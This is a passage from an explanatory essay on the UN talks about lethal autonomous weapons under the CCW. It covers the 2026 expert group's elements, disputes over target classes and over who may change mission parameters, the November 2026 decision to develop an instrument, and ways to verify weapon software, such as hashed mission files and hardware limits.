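The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) works by consensus, so any one government can block a text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records the group's conclusion that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of operations.

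From 2024, the group spent 30 days in formal meetings on a "set of elements" for a possible international instrument. It adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, contains the fullest list of measures for setting a weapon's goal.

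| Subject | Wording in the December draft, in brief | Equivalent in the radar mission |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Limit the types, and restrict the weapon to military objects | Listed types of radar |
| Duration | Limit it | Two hours |
| Area | Limit it to a defined perimeter | The 20 km by 20 km square |
| Number of engagements | Limit how many the weapon can carry out by itself | A cap, such as two attacks |
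| Mission parameters | The system cannot "significantly" modify them without human intervention, including through learning in real time | The aircraft cannot add fuel lorries to its targets |
| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in good time, and/or it destroys or disables itself | A recall order or a timer |
| Legal review | Check beforehand whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use, and review changes that significantly affect its targeting or effects | Lawyers examine the aircraft, and again after a new recogniser |

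The draft also prohibited any use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. None of the measures includes a figure, so nine hours or a perimeter around a province would still count as a limit.

Because of the "and/or" in the measure on deactivation, a weapon that destroys itself after two hours would comply even if nobody could stop it sooner. The measure would therefore have permitted the radar aircraft in the earlier example to go on attacking after the ceasefire, provided its timer worked.

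States argued over the rest of the list until the last week. The December draft mentioned "military objects", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the narrower category of objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but has returned to ordinary service by the time of the strike. The narrower category would cover the radar mission but not a mission against bridges.

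The chair's suggestions during that week also left out the number of engagements. The Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to put it back. They had a good reason, since capping the number of engagements limits the damage from a repeated mistake more directly than limits on time and area do. For example, an aircraft with twenty small bombs can do a great deal of harm in ten minutes.

States also disagreed over whether all the measures were required as a minimum or were optional, so that a commander could set a time limit without limiting the area. Canada said that the measures should depend on the context and were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" turned essential safeguards into options. The Red Cross said that every measure was necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary, and pointed out that armed forces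 already apply such limits.

Israel objected to the word order in the December draft, which called for "human judgement and control". It said this pairing invited people to read the phrase as a demand for continuous human control during the operation, and it welcomed the chair's change to "control and human judgment". Singapore raised a practical problem with a related proposal, which would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

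The final report confirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened it by getting references removed to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

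The loss of "design and development" is probably the most serious of these changes for control of the goal. A weapon may learn to attack generators instead of radars long before any commander uses it. Rules that cover only its use would apply after that mistake had been made, and to a commander who cannot see it. Legal reviews can catch some of these mistakes. The final report still includes such reviews, but Turkey stated that each country would conduct them according to its own obligations.

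### Who may change the mission parameters?

The measure on mission parameters comes closest to a rule about the goal itself. The engineering it requires, such as signed files and locked learning, already exists, and the hard part is deciding what counts as a change.

The group's December draft barred only "significant" changes. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported concern about that word the following month. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair presented a new draft on 3 September that replaced "substantially" with "material" in what appears to be the same measure, because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2026) described the measure more strictly, as an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

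"Material" is not much clearer, because a small change to a setting can have a large effect. For example, the software might lower the score that an object needs to count as a radar. In the earlier invented figures, moving from the strict match to the looser one raised the number of wrongly flagged objects from 0.4 to 4. An engineer might regard that adjustment as minor, even though it could expose more people driving lorries and tractors to attack. States should therefore judge a change by what it allows the weapon to attack. The simplest way to avoid arguing over which changes are material is to ban all changes by the system.

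Before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate said that paragraph 36D does not rule out autonomous functions that a weapon performs within mission parameters a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript.

Turkey's reading is sensible for navigation. An aircraft that flies round a storm changes its route, which is a means, but not its goal. Self-protection is less straightforward. Suppose an anti-aircraft gun fires at the aircraft. If the commander authorised attacks on anything that fires at it, destroying the gun falls within the parameters. If the commander authorised attacks only on radars, by Turkey's test the aircraft may dodge or jam the gun but not bomb it. Planners can settle this by listing what the aircraft may attack in self-defence.

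This reading also exposes a weakness in the measure, because software doesn't need to alter parameters that are already wide enough. If a government authorised attacks on "anything that threatens our ports", the weapon could choose fuel depots, radio masts or barracks without changing its parameters. A ban on changing the parameters protects people only if other rules keep them narrow, which is why the dispute over the menu matters.

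Turkey, which makes armed drones, added that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Other governments did not have to accept these positions.

### A specific group or a class of targets

The American and international texts draw a similar boundary for rules about autonomous weapons. The American class of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that attack only a specific group of targets an operator has selected. The UN group borrowed the idea for paragraph 25, which describes the weapons the elements cover. Some delegations wanted the word "specific" before "group of targets", and Nigeria supported this, according to another United Nations transcript.

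The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then recorded the group's understanding of the phrase. A specific group of targets is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. With a category or class of targets, the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage. A weapon that attacks members of a class still fits the description, even though people defined the class.

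Two versions of the radar mission fall on opposite sides of this line.

| | Group version | Class version |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Destroy the five radar lorries parked at this farm | Destroy any radar of the listed types in the square |
| Who determines the targets | Staff who found the five lorries in that morning's pictures | The aircraft, by comparing signals with its list |
| What else the aircraft decides | The order, timing and direction of its attacks | The same |
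| Chair's distinction | Specific group | Class |

If the square contains only those five lorries, the two aircraft may destroy the same things. But in the group version somebody has looked at the farm, noticed whether people live there and estimated the harm, which nobody has done for any particular lorry in the class version.

The group version still allows a weapon to select individual targets. CNAS (2021) describes a US Army missile that was meant to release six smaller munitions over enemy vehicles that operators had selected as a group. Each munition would then have searched for an armoured vehicle to attack.

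The line is harder to apply when the targets move. If the five lorries drive off before the aircraft arrives, it might find two radars at the next village. An aircraft that can recognise the individual lorries, perhaps from small peculiarities in their signals, can still limit its attack to that group. An aircraft that attacks any nearby radar of the right type is choosing from a class, like the scattered swarm that hunts for single tanks.

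Staff can also name a group without having found it. They may know that an enemy regiment has twelve radars but not where they are. If the aircraft cannot tell these from another regiment's radars, naming the regiment makes no difference to what it attacks, even though the order seems to specify a particular formation. As a practical test, an order would describe a class if the weapon could strike an object that fits its criteria but that nobody had in mind.

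Another complication is the chair's statement that paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. Taken literally, this means the paragraph covers an aircraft that can hunt for a class even when its commander sends it to the farm. It would exclude only an aircraft that cannot select from a class. One advantage of this reading is that a government could not escape the rules by promising to use a weapon in its group mode. Under it, the two orders in the table would lead to different results only if they were given to aircraft with different capabilities.

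### Two more years of talks

The elements were not binding, and the group left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiations.

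Early on 21 November, countries at UN talks agreed to spend two years working on an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the path to a binding instrument is "still open".

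Supporters of negotiations already had the numbers. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour by September, of which 70 were among the treaty's 128 parties:

70 ÷ 128 ≈ 55 per cent

Under a consensus rule, 55 per cent support is not enough to reach a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Supporters could take the subject to the Assembly or hold their own conference, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise contain stricter rules but bind fewer of the countries that make these weapons.

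### Does existing law suffice?

At a preparatory meeting for the conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that international humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further prohibitions. It also argued that the weapons have advantages that could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also opposes new binding instruments because it considers existing laws sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In 2025 it told the other governments that human control is not in itself a legal requirement, according to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025).

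This position has some merit. A commander who launches the radar aircraft without being able to limit its effects already breaks the law, and a new treaty that only repeated the duty to limit those effects would not make the breach more illegal. The Red Cross itself agrees that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but holds that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack.

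But existing duties let each armed force choose the settings. Two careful legal advisers could reach opposite conclusions about a two-hour search over an inhabited square, and neither could cite a rule on area or time. Austria warned at the same preparatory meeting that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. National policies are also easy to change. A deputy secretary can waive the American reviews, and a later government can rewrite the directive without asking other countries.

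The Red Cross wants two rules that would go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons whose target criteria describe people, or that a person's presence can trigger. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would pose no risk of attacking civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. The second rule would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

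These additions would do more to control goals than making the September elements binding as they stand. They would rule out the drone in Verdiesen's example that attacks people whose faces it recognises, whatever its level of confidence. They would permit the radar mission, because its criteria describe a military vehicle. They would not protect the displaced families in the field, because the lorry beside them is still a lawful type of target. For that, a treaty would need something stricter, such as a maximum time over inhabited land without contact. The Red Cross noted that the draft measures set no such thresholds, and states are unlikely to agree on one soon, since they cannot yet agree on the word "negotiate".

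### Verifying a goal held in software

If states agreed to ban weapons that widen their own target criteria, they would need a way to verify that others were complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at an aircraft whether its mission file is lawful, and a technician can swap the files in seconds.

The December draft contained no procedure for states to check on each other. It encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It required them to have effective mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might break the law, but only internal ones. Turkey insisted that nothing in the final report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

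Outsiders can learn only a little by watching attacks, because a burnt-out radar lorry looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. A pattern of attacks would reveal more. If an aircraft whose makers say it attacks only radars keeps hitting fuel lorries, other governments can reasonably ask how it selects targets, although a person might have chosen the lorries.

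Demonstrations for inspectors would also provide limited assurance, because a state could show them an aircraft running compliant software and load different software the next day. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, but inspectors cannot observe the aircraft in combat.

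A better method would use a hash, as the signed mission file does. Before each mission, a state could deposit the hash of the mission file with a neutral body, which would learn nothing about the plan from it. After a disputed attack, the state would hand over the file, and investigators would recalculate its hash. If the two hashes matched, the file would be the one that existed before the mission.

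The state would have to add a long random number to the file first. Otherwise an enemy who obtained the hash could guess the contents. Suppose the file could name any of 10,000 squares, 50 starting times and 20 lists of targets:

10,000 × 50 × 20 = 10 million possible files

An ordinary laptop can calculate ten million hashes in about a minute and find the one that matches. If the file contains a random 128-bit number, no computer could try all the possibilities.

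The deposit still would not prove that the aircraft flew with that file. To prove that, the aircraft would need a tamper-resistant chip that recorded and signed whatever software was running, including the recogniser. Each side would suspect a chip that the other had built, so the two would have to design it together or both be allowed to take samples apart. Armed forces would worry that the chip could leak information or switch the weapon off. A state at war could also refuse to hand over the file, and the neutral body could only announce the refusal.

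Limits built into hardware are much easier to check. Inspectors can measure a fuel tank, count the warheads an aircraft carries, or set off the self-destruct timers on a random sample. An aircraft with fuel for thirty minutes cannot search for two hours, whatever its software contains. States that want to verify limits on duration, range and the number of attacks should therefore write them as limits on hardware. Inspecting hardware cannot establish which objects the aircraft will treat as radars, and hardware limits would be unpopular with armed forces that want range for other reasons.

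A rule that nobody can verify may still influence governments that intend to keep it. Their lawyers can cite it, their engineers can design weapons to comply with it, and their courts can apply it if a mission file is disclosed. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and such lasers never became a standard weapon. But armed forces want autonomous weapons far more than they wanted those lasers, so a government that suspected a rival of cheating would have a much stronger reason to cheat too.
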